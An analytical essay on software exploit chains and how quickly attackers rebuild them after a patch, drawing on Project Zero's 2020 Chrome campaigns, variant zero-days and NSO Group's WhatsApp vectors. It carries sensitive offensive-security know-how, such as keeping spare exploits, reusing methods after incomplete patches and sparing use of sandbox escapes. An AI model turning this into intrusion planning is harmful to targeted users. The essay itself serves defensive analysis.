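# Exploit chains and the cost of rebuilding an attack after one link is patched

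## What an exploit chain is, and what it costs to lose one link

An exploit chain is a computer attack that works only if several separate exploits succeed one after another. Spyware companies and government hackers use chains against web browsers and phones, where a single flaw no longer gives an attacker much access. A defender who fixes any one of the flaws stops the whole attack, at least for a while. The delay is very short if the attacker has another exploit ready, but it may last months if they have to find a new flaw. Developers of AI models now face a similar problem, because they also put several safeguards between a user and a dangerous answer and repair them one at a time.

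### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to make a system do something its owner does not want. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary definition also includes weak procedures and internal controls. In a browser or phone, the word nearly always means a mistake in the software, also called a bug or flaw. An exploit is working code that uses such a flaw. One flaw can have several exploits. Glazunov (2021), a researcher at Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown flaws, analyzed the Chrome exploits on an attacker's servers and found four for the same flaw, written for different browser versions and devices.

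A patch fixes a particular flaw so that attackers can no longer use it, but it protects a device only once it is installed. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit while no fix is available. An n-day is a flaw that the maker has already fixed but that still works on devices nobody has updated. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's yearly review. Such counts need some care because some companies use the word for any new flaw, exploited or not, as SecurityWeek pointed out in *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*, and Google has since raised its own 2024 figure from 75 to 78.

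The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. Chrome's source code is public, so an attacker can read a fix there and work out what it repairs before the update reaches users. The Chrome team at Google (2022) calls this delay between fix and update the patch gap, and said it had cut the gap from 35 days to an average of 18. The gap still existed in September 2026, during a series of attacks that the security company Proofpoint named BlueMoon. CyberInsider reported that the fix for one of the Chrome flaws used in those attacks was already in the public code, but ordinary users had no update to install. "Zero-day" seems the better word for that flaw, since users had no way to protect themselves.

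A mitigation is a protection that makes many flaws harder to exploit without fixing any one of them. Some mitigations stop a program from running data as if it were code, which breaks a whole family of exploits, whatever flaw they start from. The Chrome security team at Google (2024) distinguishes mitigations from making a class of flaws impossible and from limiting what an attacker gets from any single flaw. Such limits are the main reason chains exist.

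### The steps of a typical chain

An exploit chain might begin when someone opens a malicious web page. The browser runs code from every site its user visits, but it limits what that code can do. The first exploit gets past those limits by using a flaw in the renderer, the part of the browser that draws pages and runs their scripts. The attacker's own code then runs inside the renderer.

Controlling the renderer gives the attacker little by itself, because the renderer runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it cannot read the user's files or control other programs. The attacker needs another exploit to escape the sandbox, usually one that uses a flaw in a more privileged part of the browser or in the operating system. A further exploit against the operating system's core then gives the attacker the highest level of control over the device, a step called privilege escalation.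 Only then can the attacker install spyware that reads everything on the machine.

Real chains vary from this pattern. Stone (2021), also of Project Zero, tabulated the exploits that one attacker was serving from a handful of websites in October 2020. Against Chrome on Android, the attacker had a renderer exploit and a sandbox escape, and Project Zero could not recover the rest. Against Chrome on Windows, the table lists the sandbox escape as "not needed", presumably because the attacker could reach the Windows flaw from inside the sandbox and use one exploit both to escape it and to gain higher privileges. The attacker used the same renderer exploit against Chrome on both systems and against Samsung's browser, but the later steps differed. The sandbox escape was an n-day for Samsung's browser but had to be a zero-day for Chrome on Android.

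The order of the steps also lets an attacker use the later ones sparingly. Earlier in 2020, Google Project Zero had found two servers run by the same attacker, one targeting Windows users and the other Android users. In some cases the server first used only the renderer exploit and collected dozens of details about the device from inside the sandbox. The operator then decided whether to send the sandbox escape. This makes sense if the escape is more valuable than the renderer exploit, since every use risks discovery.

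Newer chains have the same structure, sometimes with more links. A Proofpoint researcher told CyberScoop that BlueMoon runs code in the browser's sandbox, escapes it and then takes system privileges on Windows, and that attackers were using all three flaws before the public had patches. *Coruna* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes an iPhone kit with five complete chains and 23 exploits, which together covered iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023. In the list of these exploits in Paganini's *Google uncovers Coruna iOS Exploit Kit targeting iOS 13–17.2.1* (2026), at least five do the same first job of taking control of memory in the process that displays web pages. Others exist only to get past pointer authentication, a mitigation that catches tampering with the addresses a program jumps to, so a mitigation can add a link to the chain.

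### Why one flaw stopped being enough

When Google launched Chrome in 2008, its developers assumed that attackers would find flaws. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained that perfect code was almost impossible in a project of that size and complexity, and that the sandbox was there for when something went wrong. But several web pages could still share one renderer process, so until about 2015 a single flaw could be enough to steal a user's secrets from other websites. Google then spent years separating sites from one another, a project called Site Isolation. In 2022 the Chrome team wrote that one bug was "almost never sufficient to do anything really bad", and that attackers often had to chain at least two.

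Better defences can make the statistics look worse. If an attack that used to take one flaw now takes three, the same number of successful attacks produces three times as many exploited flaws for researchers to find. Charrier and colleagues partly attribute the rise in mobile zero-days, from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025, to this effect, because several of the chains they saw contained three or more flaws. They also say that researchers recovered more complete chains in 2025 than before, which would also raise the count, so it is hard to say how much of the rise reflects longer chains.

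Not every attack needs a chain. The same review describes attackers who sent malicious images to Samsung phones. A system service processed the images with an unprotected image library, and one memory flaw gave the attackers access to all the photos and videos on the phone. They didn't need to escape a sandbox or take over the operating system, because those files were what they wanted, or at least enough to be useful. Business software and network equipment can often be compromised through a single flaw as well, and those products made up a record 48% of the zero-days of 2025, while browsers fell below 10%. Some of that shift may be due to attackers getting better at hiding, as Charrier and colleagues admit. But an attacker who loses a link in a chain against a hard target can switch to an easier target instead of rebuilding.

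### Does one broken step force a rebuild?

The best-known argument that it does comes from the American arms maker Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) borrowed the term "kill chain" from military targeting doctrine and applied it to intrusions into computer networks. It divides an intrusion into seven phases. The attacker studies the target, packs an exploit and a backdoor into a file, delivers the file, triggers the exploit, installs the backdoor, opens a channel to control it from outside, and goes after the data. Exploitation is only one of the seven phases, so most links in a kill chain are not exploits.

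They argue that the intruder has to get through every phase, so "just one mitigation breaks the chain". Intruders of this kind try repeatedly, and they reuse tools and infrastructure to keep that affordable. The defender can learn from every attempt, even a failed one, about the phases that did not fail. If the defender reconstructs the whole intrusion, including what would have happened had the email got through, they can recognise and block each reused part. The intruder then has to change every phase to succeed, not just the one that failed.

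They support this with three emails that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009. The one on 3 March went to five employees and carried a PDF that exploited a flaw that Adobe had acknowledged twelve days earlier and would not patch for another week. The next day's email had different bait but the same exploit and backdoor. On 23 March the attacker sent a PowerPoint file with an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that nobody on the defending side knew about. Microsoft acknowledged it ten days later and patched it on 12 May, seven weeks after the email. But the attacker had reused the internet address from 4 March, the method of packing the file and the backdoor, and Lockheed Martin's team blocked the email on delivery despite the zero-day.

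This is good evidence that a reused part can make an attack fail even when its most expensive link is brand new. But it is one company's account of three emails in three weeks, and the parts that gave the attacker away were easy to replace. An attacker who understood the failure could presumably change an internet address and a backdoor much faster than find another zero-day. A seven-month campaign described in the same paper points the same way. In December, the defenders blocked delivery and discovered a new zero-day in the process. In March, the attacker kept that exploit but changed the packaging and the delivery route, and got past the December defences for those phases. Another defence still stopped the attempt.

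The opposite view expects attackers to behave this way in general. It treats the links as interchangeable, so any exploit that does the same job can replace the broken link, and the other links can stay. Google Project Zero described the chains on the two servers of early 2020 as modular and interchangeable by design. The strongest evidence is in the Chrome exploits that Glazunov studied there. The attacker had exploits for four flaws, all in the component that compiles web scripts to make them run faster. Glazunov judged most flaws of this kind "almost interchangeable", which makes the next exploit faster to write. His account gives the order in which the attacker used them, shown here with a letter for each flaw.

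| Chrome versions attacked | Flaw used | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 37–58 | A | Patch for A |
| 60–63 | B | A code change that did not fix B |
| 63–67 | C | Hardening against a different type of attack |
| 68–72 | B, with a reworked exploit | A new memory protection |
| 69–79 | D | Patch for D |
| 78–80 | B, reworked again | Patch for B, February 2020 |

Chrome 59 is the only version in the range without an exploit. At least three of the flaws (B, C and D) were probably zero-days when the attacker used them. Twice, the attacker switched to another flaw when it could have repaired a broken exploit for B fairly easily. Glazunov infers that it was choosing the more reliable of several good options. On that reading, it held spares, meaning working exploits ready for when a link fails. Half of the breaks in the table came from changes to Chrome that did not fix the flaw in use, so counting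 only patches understates how often a link fails. The table gives the order of events but only one date, so we can't use it to work out how many days each swap took. A better-dated case comes from October 2020, when the same attacker replaced a patched Chrome exploit while Project Zero was watching.

Replacing a patched link may take little work even without a spare. Google (2023) found that 17 of the 41 zero-days exploited in 2022 were variants, new exploits for flaws closely related to ones already reported. An attacker who knows where the last flaw was has a good idea of where to look for the next. A link can also remain useful after the one before it is patched. Late in 2025 Charrier and colleagues obtained a three-part chain against a SonicWall remote-access appliance. Two of the parts were n-days, one of them fixed in March 2024, and the third was a zero-day that raised the attacker's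 privileges to full control. They note that the zero-day would have worked just as well behind any newly found flaw that let an attacker run code on the device.

But flaws are interchangeable only within limits. Glazunov's flaws all did the same opening job in one browser component, so his findings are weak evidence about the other links. The 2025 sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues examined all went through a component of the operating system or the hardware, rather than attacking the browser's sandbox in general. One worked through software for a particular make of graphics chip, so it was useless on phones with another chip, and a replacement would have to fit the same hardware or the attacker would lose those targets. Mitigations against memory flaws, like those Apple tested by trying to rebuild six exploit chains against them, aim to make swapping harder still. Google also reported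 that in 2022 different attackers were increasingly using the same flaws, which means a spare flaw can be patched because of someone else's attacks before its owner needs it.

The two views conflict less than they first seem to, because they assume different defenders. Lockheed Martin's team watched whole intrusions and could block anything it recognised. A software maker that patches one flaw protects every updated user from that flaw, but does not affect the attacker's other exploits, servers and backdoors. An intermediate case is when researchers capture a whole chain and report every flaw in it, as Project Zero tried to do in 2020. The attacker then loses all the links at about the same time, and being able to swap links helps little unless the attacker has a spare for each.

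### Putting numbers on it

A simple model shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that a chain works for U months on average before a patch or some other change breaks one of its links, and that the attacker then needs R months to get it working again. R is the replacement time. Over many rounds of this, the share of time for which the chain works is

availability = U / (U + R)

U depends on how long the links last and how many there are. Take a chain of three links, each of which lasts 12 months on average. If breaks come at random and at a steady rate, then each link breaks once every 12 months on average and the chain as a whole suffers three breaks in that time, so U is 4 months. What remains is R, and here are three cases:

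| What the attacker has to do | R (months) | Share of time the chain works | Days lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put in a spare | 0.1 | 4 / 4.1 = 98% | about 9 |
| Build one link anew | 1 | 4 / 5 = 80% | 73 |
| Build all three anew, one after another | 3 | 4 / 7 = 57% | about 156 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured a 12-month lifetime or a one-month rebuild for these cases. The table is meant to show how much the three rows differ even though the chain and the rate at which the defender breaks it are the same in each. Three breaks a year are a nuisance for an attacker with spares, but they put an attacker who has to start over each time out of action for five months of the year.

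The model also suggests that extra layers of defence hurt an attacker who rebuilds one link at a time more than one who keeps spares. Doubling the number of links to six reduces U to 2 months. The attacker who rebuilds one link at a time then drops from 80% to 67%. The attacker with spares drops from 98% to 95% and would hardly notice, at least in terms of time.

The model leaves out money. An attacker who keeps a three-link chain working with spares uses up about three exploits a year, and must have each replacement ready before a link breaks. Spares can also stop working before they are used. If they break as often as exploits in use, an attacker who keeps one spare for every link has six exploits to maintain and needs about six new ones a year. That probably overstates the number, since defenders are less likely to catch an exploit that nobody has used. Still, an attacker has to be fairly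 rich, or buy from one who is, to reach 98% availability.

The model assumes that links break independently, but researchers sometimes catch a whole chain at once, and a single discovery can then move the attacker from the second row of the table to the third. The model also assumes that nothing breaks while the chain is already down. With a one-month rebuild, there is about a 15% chance that one of the two surviving links breaks in the meantime, so 80% is slightly too high, and the error grows with longer rebuilds. The attacker does better against targets who don't install their updates, which the model leaves out, because a patched link still works against them as an n-day. The SonicWall chain relied on two n-days.

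A patch therefore gives the defender R. Patching more often gives the defender more of these intervals but does not make them longer. Their length depends on whether the attacker has spare links and how much of the old chain still works with a replacement. Defenders can rarely see either, and most of what is known about them comes from cases where someone observed an attacker losing a link or later obtained the records.

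## October 2020: a patched Chrome exploit is replaced within two weeks

In October 2020, researchers at Google Project Zero were downloading exploits from an attacker's servers when Google patched one of the Chrome flaws the exploits used. The attacker switched to a different Chrome flaw while the researchers were still watching. The dates of the two patches set an upper limit on how long the switch took. Outsiders usually know less than this about a replaced link.

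### Two campaigns by one attacker

Project Zero had found this attacker's earlier pair of servers while working with Google's Threat Analysis Group on new ways to catch zero-days in use. The attacker ran a watering hole attack, using websites its targets were likely to visit to send chosen visitors on to the servers. The servers' Chrome exploits used four flaws in all, one of which was still a zero-day when Project Zero found the servers. After exploiting Chrome, the Windows server used two sandbox escapes, which relied on three zero-days between them, and the Android server used n-days to take full control of older phones. Project Zero thought that such a capable attacker probably had Android zero-days too, but didn't find any.

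Google patched the Chrome zero-day on 24 February (Groß and Glazunov, 2020, *CVE-2020-6418*). The three Windows flaws were fixed in April, according to the security news site The Record. So by the end of April, none of the zero-days that Project Zero had seen the attacker use still worked against people who had installed the updates. By October the attacker had seven others. Six months is a very loose upper limit on the time it took to replace everything, because the attacker may already have had some of the seven and nobody outside knows when the set was complete.

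In October, about two dozen websites were sending visitors to two new servers. Server 1 at first responded only to iPhones and Windows computers. Server 2 responded to Android phones, and only from a much smaller range of internet addresses. Stone lists what Project Zero collected, arranged here by each flaw's role in the attack.

| Server | Target | Running code in the browser | Escaping the sandbox | Taking full control |
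|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chrome on Windows | FreeType flaw (CVE-2020-15999) | Not needed | Flaw in a Windows encryption driver |
| 1 | Safari on iPhone | Flaw in Apple's font code | Not needed | Two flaws in the core of iOS |
| 2 | Chrome on Android | FreeType flaw | Flaw in Chrome for Android | Unknown |
| 2 | Samsung's browser on Android | FreeType flaw | Chromium n-day | Unknown |
| 1, later | Chrome on Android | V8 flaw (CVE-2020-16009) | Unknown | Unknown |

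FreeType is a library that Chrome uses to draw fonts, and V8 is the part of Chrome that runs web scripts. The codes are entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. All the flaws in the table except the Chromium n-day were zero-days, seven in total. With the four from February, that makes at least 11 zero-days in less than a year. The total is probably higher, because Project Zero tested only iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers and did not recover all the Android links.

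The attacker used the FreeType flaw to open three of the four original chains. This avoided the need for a separate flaw for each browser, but it also let Google break the chains against Chrome on Windows and Android with one patch. A fix in Chrome protects users of Samsung's browser only once Samsung adopts it, and until then an attacker doesn't have to replace the patched link. Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) describes a chain from December 2022 that worked against the latest version of Samsung's browser, which was running on seven-month-old Chromium code. Two of its links were n-days. One was in a graphics driver whose maker had released a fix in January 2022, but Android's security bulletin did not include that fix until June 2023.

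Stone thinks two coordinated operators ran the October servers. Both used the FreeType flaw, but the code around the exploit was quite different, and the servers went offline at different times. If she is right, the operators presumably got their exploits from the same source, and a replacement could go to both.

### How long the swap took

Tenable, a security company, dates the FreeType patch to 20 October and the V8 patch to 2 November in its post *CVE-2020-15999, CVE-2020-17087*. The attacker introduced the V8 exploit between the two patches, so the replacement took at most 13 days. Bommana (2020) writes in *Stable Channel Update for Desktop*, the release notes for the V8 patch, that two Google researchers reported the V8 flaw on 29 October. If they learned of the flaw from the attacker's server, the replacement took at most nine days.

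The same dates limit how long the attacker could use the new exploit against updated browsers. If the attacker switched on 21 October, the new exploit worked for 12 days before Google patched the V8 flaw too. If the switch came on 29 October, it worked for four. The first link therefore worked against updated browsers for between 31% and 92% of the 13 days between the two patches. The interruption was more gradual than these figures imply, because Google releases each Chrome update over days or weeks, and the old exploit still worked on browsers that had not yet received it.

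It is less clear which chain the attacker repaired, because Stone's post gives two accounts. In her summary of server 1, she writes that the attacker replaced the Chrome exploit with the V8 one after Google patched the FreeType flaw. Until then, server 1 had targeted Chrome only on Windows, so this seems to mean that the Windows chain got a new first link. But her table lists the V8 flaw only for Chrome on Android, with a note that server 1 delivered it after server 2 had gone down and the FreeType patch was out. The Windows row still lists the FreeType flaw.

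Replacement time runs until the whole attack works again. On Windows, the rest of the chain still worked. Ben Hawkes, Project Zero's technical lead, said on 30 October that the attacker had used the flaw in the encryption driver to escape the sandbox, and that he expected a patch on 10 November. So if server 1 sent the V8 exploit to Windows users, the attacker had a complete chain again within nine days by replacing only one link.

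On Android, Project Zero got only the V8 exploit from server 1. The sandbox escape from server 2 stayed unpatched until 2 November, so the attacker could have reused it, but the researchers did not see this happen. They also did not see how the attacker took full control of the phone. On this reading, the attacker had a new first link, but it is unclear whether the whole attack worked again. The summary is probably more reliable, since "replaced" is an odd word for an exploit against phones that server 1 had not served before.

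### Was the V8 exploit a spare?

The published evidence doesn't show whether the attacker already had the V8 exploit or built it after 20 October. Groß (2021) found the V8 flaw in both the Chrome version that fixed the FreeType flaw and earlier versions, so the attacker could have prepared the exploit well in advance. He thought the flaw was quite difficult to trigger by fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of generated input until something breaks) and that it was at least as likely that someone had found it by studying the code. Most teams would probably need more than nine days to find a flaw like this and write a reliable exploit for it.

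This attacker may have been able to build a replacement faster than most teams. The new flaw was in the V8 compiler, like the attacker's four earlier ones, so it may have had half-finished work to draw on. Still, it seems likelier that the attacker had a spare exploit ready, especially as it had probably kept spares before. Project Zero saw only the delivery, which would look the same whether the exploit was a spare or newly built.

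Server 2 went down about 36 hours after Project Zero started downloading from it, before the researchers could get the last link of either Android chain. Server 1 stayed up for over a week. The unknown entries in the table therefore mark links the researchers didn't see, which the attacker may or may not have had.

The attacker and the defender were also both unusual. Google makes Chrome, had a copy of the new exploit, and released a fix four days after the report. The replacement might have lasted much longer against a company that heard about the attacks late, or from someone else. Google did not publicly name the attacker. CCDCOE's *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*, an entry in a cyber law collection, cites a report by *MIT Technology Review* that the hackers were Western government operatives running a counterterrorism operation. A group that can use 11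 zero-days in a year is presumably among the fastest at replacing a patched exploit, and an attacker with only one exploit would do much worse.

### Variants and incomplete patches

An attacker without a spare exploit may still be able to replace a patched link with little work if the patch is incomplete. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone examined the 24 zero-days that researchers caught in use that year. Six were closely related to flaws already public, and in some cases the attacker only needed to change a line or two of code to have a working zero-day again.

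| Product | Earlier flaw | How the 2020 flaw differed |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Three flaws exploited from December 2018 on | The same mistake, in another place |
| Firefox | Mozilla found it in November 2018 | The same kind of mistake, slightly later in the same operation |
| Chrome for Android | Researchers reported two in August and September 2019 | Almost the same mistake as the September flaw, reached by another route |
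| Windows printing component | Attackers exploited it in an earlier year | A different type of message to the same component |
| FreeType, in Chrome | A Project Zero researcher reported it in November 2014 | A different error in calculating the same image size |
| Safari | Microsoft received the report in November 2014 | The same missing check, in Apple's version of the code |

The FreeType and Safari flaws in this table come from the October campaign. The V8 flaw that replaced the FreeType one is not among the six, nor are the four zero-days from February. Groß looked for variants of the V8 flaw and found none. So the attacker benefited from an old incomplete patch when it built its first October chains but, as far as anyone can tell, not when it replaced the patched FreeType exploit.

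FreeType's 2014 fix added a check that rejected images above a certain size, but the program ran this check after it had truncated the image's dimensions. The 2020 fix moved the check earlier in the same function. Stone notes that checking the original dimensions in 2014 would have prevented both flaws.

She calls a patch complete if it is both correct, meaning it completely stops anyone from exploiting the flaw, and comprehensive, meaning it also covers every other place where the same mistake occurs. Software makers often block only the route that the captured exploit took. The attacker then has to find another route to the same mistake, but already knows the component and can reuse the method that turns the mistake into control of the program. Developing that method is a large part of the work for many exploits, so the replacement takes much less effort than the original.

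The Internet Explorer flaws are the clearest example. Google's Threat Analysis Group attributed four exploits from December 2018 to January 2020 to the same attacker, which used the same type of flaw and the same exploitation method each time. Stone compares this to "plug and play". Microsoft's patch for the September 2019 flaw did not stop the test code written for that flaw, so Microsoft issued another patch in November. Researchers caught the next exploit about two months later, in January.

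But attackers don't always exploit the gap left by an incomplete patch. Google fixed a V8 flaw in November 2019 after two outside researchers reported it. In February 2020 Glazunov discovered that attackers had been exploiting the flaw, and that the patch had left another way to trigger it. Stone says that changing a couple of lines would have revived the exploit. Judging by the dates, this is flaw D in the earlier table of the attacker's Chrome exploits. If so, the attacker was using flaw B against the newest Chrome versions at the time, and either hadn't noticed the gap in the patch or didn't need it. Google's second patch closed the gap but introduced a new vulnerability.

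### Does a complete patch send the attacker back to the start?

Stone argues that an attacker has failed when defenders catch its zero-day, and that defenders should then aim to make it "start from scratch". The attacker would have to find a new flaw, spend time learning a new part of the software, and develop a new exploitation method. In *0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation in 2022…so far*, Stone (2022) adds that software makers usually patch the flaw but less often block the exploitation method. When the method isn't blocked, the attacker keeps the part of its work that is easiest to reuse with the next flaw.

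Windows provides some evidence for this. *We're All in this Together* (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024) reports that more than half of the Windows zero-days exploited in 2019 were in a single component, Win32k. Microsoft then spent several years restricting access to it, and by 2023 the flaws that attackers used to raise their privileges on Windows were spread over many components. Attackers now have to study and write exploits for many more parts of Windows to keep the same capability.

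The October swap is a problem for the argument, though. Stone lists three patches from 2020 as inadequate, and the October FreeType patch is not among them, so Google seems to have fixed the flaw properly. The attacker still had a replacement within nine days. If the V8 exploit was a spare, no FreeType patch could have slowed the swap, because the spare had nothing to do with FreeType. A complete patch prevents the attacker from easily replacing an exploit with one based on a related flaw. It doesn't stop the attacker from using an unrelated spare they already have, though they must then build a new exploit from scratch to replace that spare.

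For the same reason, it is hard to say how many attacks better patches would have prevented. Stone says that six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020, or one in four, could potentially have been avoided. That may be true of those flaws, but an attacker with other options would have used another one. Two of the six cases are also weaker than the rest. Stone doubts that anyone really exploited the Firefox flaw, since nobody found a practical way to do it, and she concedes that Apple could not necessarily have been expected to pick up a fix for a report about Microsoft's code. Without those two, the count is four out of 24, or 17%, which is still a lot of avoidable work for defenders.

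Variants made up a larger share of exploited zero-days in 2022 than in 2020. Stone found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days exploited in the first half of 2022 were variants, and the count for the whole year was 17 of 41, a slightly smaller share. Google's possible explanations for the rise since 2020 are that defenders are getting better at recognising variants or at catching them in use, that attackers are using more of them, and that software makers are fixing flaws less thoroughly. It thinks the cause is probably a combination of these. There seems to be no comparable figure for more recent years, because Google's reviews of 2023 and 2025 don't count variants.

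Eight of the 17 variants in 2022 were related to flaws that attackers had already exploited as zero-days, seven of which were exploited in 2021. These cases should worry software makers most, because the makers had a real attack to learn from, and within about a year somebody was exploiting a closely related flaw.

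## NSO Group and WhatsApp: three ways in, 2018 to 2020

WhatsApp and its owner Meta sued NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company, in October 2019. NSO's executives had to testify under oath, so the case shows some of what happens on the attacker's side when a link breaks, which outsiders usually don't see. Between 2018 and 2020, NSO got into phones through WhatsApp in three successive ways, codenamed Heaven, Eden and Erised. WhatsApp broke all three, and NSO replaced at least the first two. The first replacement took about two months. The second probably took longer, but its date is vague.

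### Pegasus and its entry points

Pegasus is spyware that NSO licenses to governments. Amnesty International's *Inside Pegasus* (2026) describes the system using internal NSO documents made public through the lawsuit. The customer has a dashboard and a server for the collected data, usually on its own premises. NSO runs most of the rest, including the accounts that send the attacks and a network of relays that hides where they come from. To infect a phone, an operator enters its number. The system checks the phone's operating system (Android or iOS), whether it is switched on and which apps it has, which helps determine how to attack it. Once the phone is infected, the operator can read its messages and photos, follow its location and turn on its microphone.

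NSO calls a way of infecting a phone a vector. Amnesty notes that the company uses the word loosely, sometimes for a particular exploit and sometimes for a whole capability, such as infecting phones through WhatsApp. A vector is therefore closer to the front end of a chain than to a single link, since it covers the delivery route and the exploits that get the spyware running. Some vectors need the target to click on something, while others, usually called zero-click, need no action from the target. *WhatsApp lawyers press NSO executives on deployment of 'invisible' Pegasus spyware* (Swift, 2025) reported that NSO executives accepted at trial that the financial value of Pegasus depended on zero-click installation.

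This design makes vectors easy to swap. The set of vectors keeps changing as NSO develops new ones and phone makers patch the exploits in old ones. An operator who loses a vector still has the same dashboard, relay network and spyware, and can use any other vector that works on the phone.

WhatsApp was a good entry point because so many people have it on their phones. According to WhatsApp, NSO reverse-engineered the app's code and built its own modified version, the WhatsApp Installation Server. This program connected to WhatsApp's servers as if it were the real app and sent messages that the real app could not send. It collected details about the target phone's operating system and memory, then made the phone install Pegasus. An NSO customer only had to enter the target's phone number and press a button.

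### What NSO admitted and what the court found

Most of the dates come from WhatsApp's motion for summary judgment, a request that the judge decide the case without a trial because there is no real dispute about the facts. The unredacted motion became public in November 2024, and The Record's *1,400 Pegasus spyware infections detailed in WhatsApp’s lawsuit filings* and CyberScoop's *NSO Group used WhatsApp exploits after the messaging app sued* reported its contents. WhatsApp's lawyers based much of their account on testimony from Tamir Gazneli, NSO's head of research and development. The dates are therefore mostly an opponent's summary of what NSO's own engineer said, which is stronger evidence than an allegation but weaker than a court finding.

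| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About April 2018 | NSO tests Heaven on WhatsApp's servers and gives it to customers shortly afterwards | WhatsApp's motion |
| September and December 2018 | WhatsApp updates defeat Heaven | WhatsApp's motion; an NSO employee's complaint in December |
| February 2019 | NSO creates Eden | WhatsApp's motion, citing Gazneli |
| April and May 2019 | Customers use Eden against about 1,400 devices | NSO's admission, according to WhatsApp |
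| 12 May 2019 | WhatsApp closes the route that Eden used | WhatsApp's later motion for an injunction |
| 29 October 2019 | WhatsApp and Meta sue | Court record |
| Late 2019 to May 2020 | Erised in use | Gazneli's testimony, according to press reports |
| Some time after May 2020 | Changes to WhatsApp block Erised | WhatsApp's motion |

The Hacker News' *Pegasus Spyware via Whatsapp Exploit* (2024) identifies Eden with the flaw CVE-2019-3568. The date Erised was introduced comes from 9to5Mac's coverage of the trial.

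NSO responded to the motion by repeating that only its customers operate Pegasus and said that WhatsApp's claims would fail in court. On 20 December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. The ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024), does not name Heaven, Eden or Erised, so the court never confirmed their dates. Hamilton did find that NSO redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection after WhatsApp first fixed the breach. She also rejected NSO's argument about its customers, because the federal law covers anyone who conspires in the hacking.

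The timeline runs from April 2018 to May 2020 partly because Hamilton ordered NSO to disclose information for the year before the alleged attack and the year after it, from 29 April 2018 to 10 May 2020. NSO's witnesses refused to answer questions about anything outside those dates, according to WhatsApp and Meta's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025). The evidence of Erised's use therefore ends in May 2020, and nobody outside NSO knows how much longer it worked or whether there was a fourth vector.

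NSO had wanted an even narrower view of the case. In June 2020 its lawyers wrote that WhatsApp alleged about 40 days of activity in spring 2019, and added: "And since May 13, 2019? Nothing." Read literally, this describes only what WhatsApp had alleged, and WhatsApp seems not to have known about Erised at the time. But according to Gazneli's later testimony, NSO used Erised for months after May 13.

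### How long the replacements took

The gap between Heaven and Eden is usually given as two months, from December 2018 to February 2019. The sources give only the months, so it could be anywhere from 32 to 89 days. WhatsApp's account doesn't make clear what each update did, and if the September 2018 update had already stopped Heaven, the gap would be four to six months. The December update was certainly enough to stop Heaven. That month an NSO employee told colleagues in a WhatsApp message that WhatsApp had changed its servers in a way that made all installations fail.

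WhatsApp runs the servers that every message passes through, so it could break Heaven for every target at once. NSO could not keep attacking users who hadn't updated, as attackers who exploit browsers can.

Eden appears to be a rebuild rather than a spare, unlike the Chrome exploit that turned up within nine days in October 2020. WhatsApp says NSO created Eden in response to the updates. According to WhatsApp, Gazneli testified that the main difference between Heaven and Eden was the route. Heaven used NSO's own relay server, while Eden had to go through WhatsApp's relay servers, which carry data between two users once they are connected. NSO seems to have kept the rest of the method, including the modified app, the use of malformed messages and Pegasus itself. It is unclear whether Eden exploited the same flaw on the phone as Heaven. NSO never produced its source code in a form WhatsApp's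 experts could use, because it let only Israeli citizens view the code, and only in Israel.

So NSO needed one to three months to change one part of an attack when it already had the others. That was slower than the Chrome case, but it fits the idea that rebuilding takes less work when the attacker can keep most of the chain.

Eden lasted for 73 to 100 days before WhatsApp closed it on 12 May 2019. The filings say only that NSO developed Erised afterwards. If "late 2019" means October to December, customers waited between 142 and 233 days for it. I calculated that range from a journalist's paraphrase, so it deserves little weight. NSO may also have finished Erised earlier and held it back while WhatsApp was on alert.

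These figures give a rough value for the availability in the earlier model. Assuming customers had Heaven from 1 May 2018, there are 740 days between that date and 10 May 2020, when the evidence ends. If Heaven worked until December, the two gaps total 174 to 322 days, so the WhatsApp route worked for 56% to 76% of the time. If Heaven had already failed in September, the share could be as low as 44%. In the model, availability was 80% for an attacker who rebuilt one link at a time and 57% for one who rebuilt the whole chain.

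Each fix to WhatsApp delayed NSO by at least a month, and together the fixes closed this route for between a quarter and a half of the two years. That seems like a long time, given that WhatsApp mostly didn't know about the attacker. WhatsApp dates its discovery of the attack to May 2019, so the updates that broke Heaven in 2018 were probably general security work. The change that broke Erised may have been too. Only the fix for Eden was clearly a response to an attack that WhatsApp had seen.

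But NSO could also install Pegasus without WhatsApp. Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025), its statement on the verdict, describes many other installation methods that exploited other companies' technology, including browsers and operating systems. A customer whose target had a suitable phone could presumably have used one of those while NSO worked on Eden. According to TechCentral, Gazneli said NSO's tools broke into thousands of devices between 2018 and 2020, so Eden can account for only part of the total. For many targets, NSO may have needed almost no time to replace a blocked WhatsApp vector. This can't be settled from the court record, which covers only the vectors that used WhatsApp.

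### Rebuilding as evidence

The lawsuit let WhatsApp penalize NSO without having to find the next flaw, and NSO's rebuilding of its attack strengthened the case. One part of the federal law requires intent to defraud, which NSO denied. Hamilton held that redesigning Pegasus after WhatsApp's first fix was enough to prove that intent.

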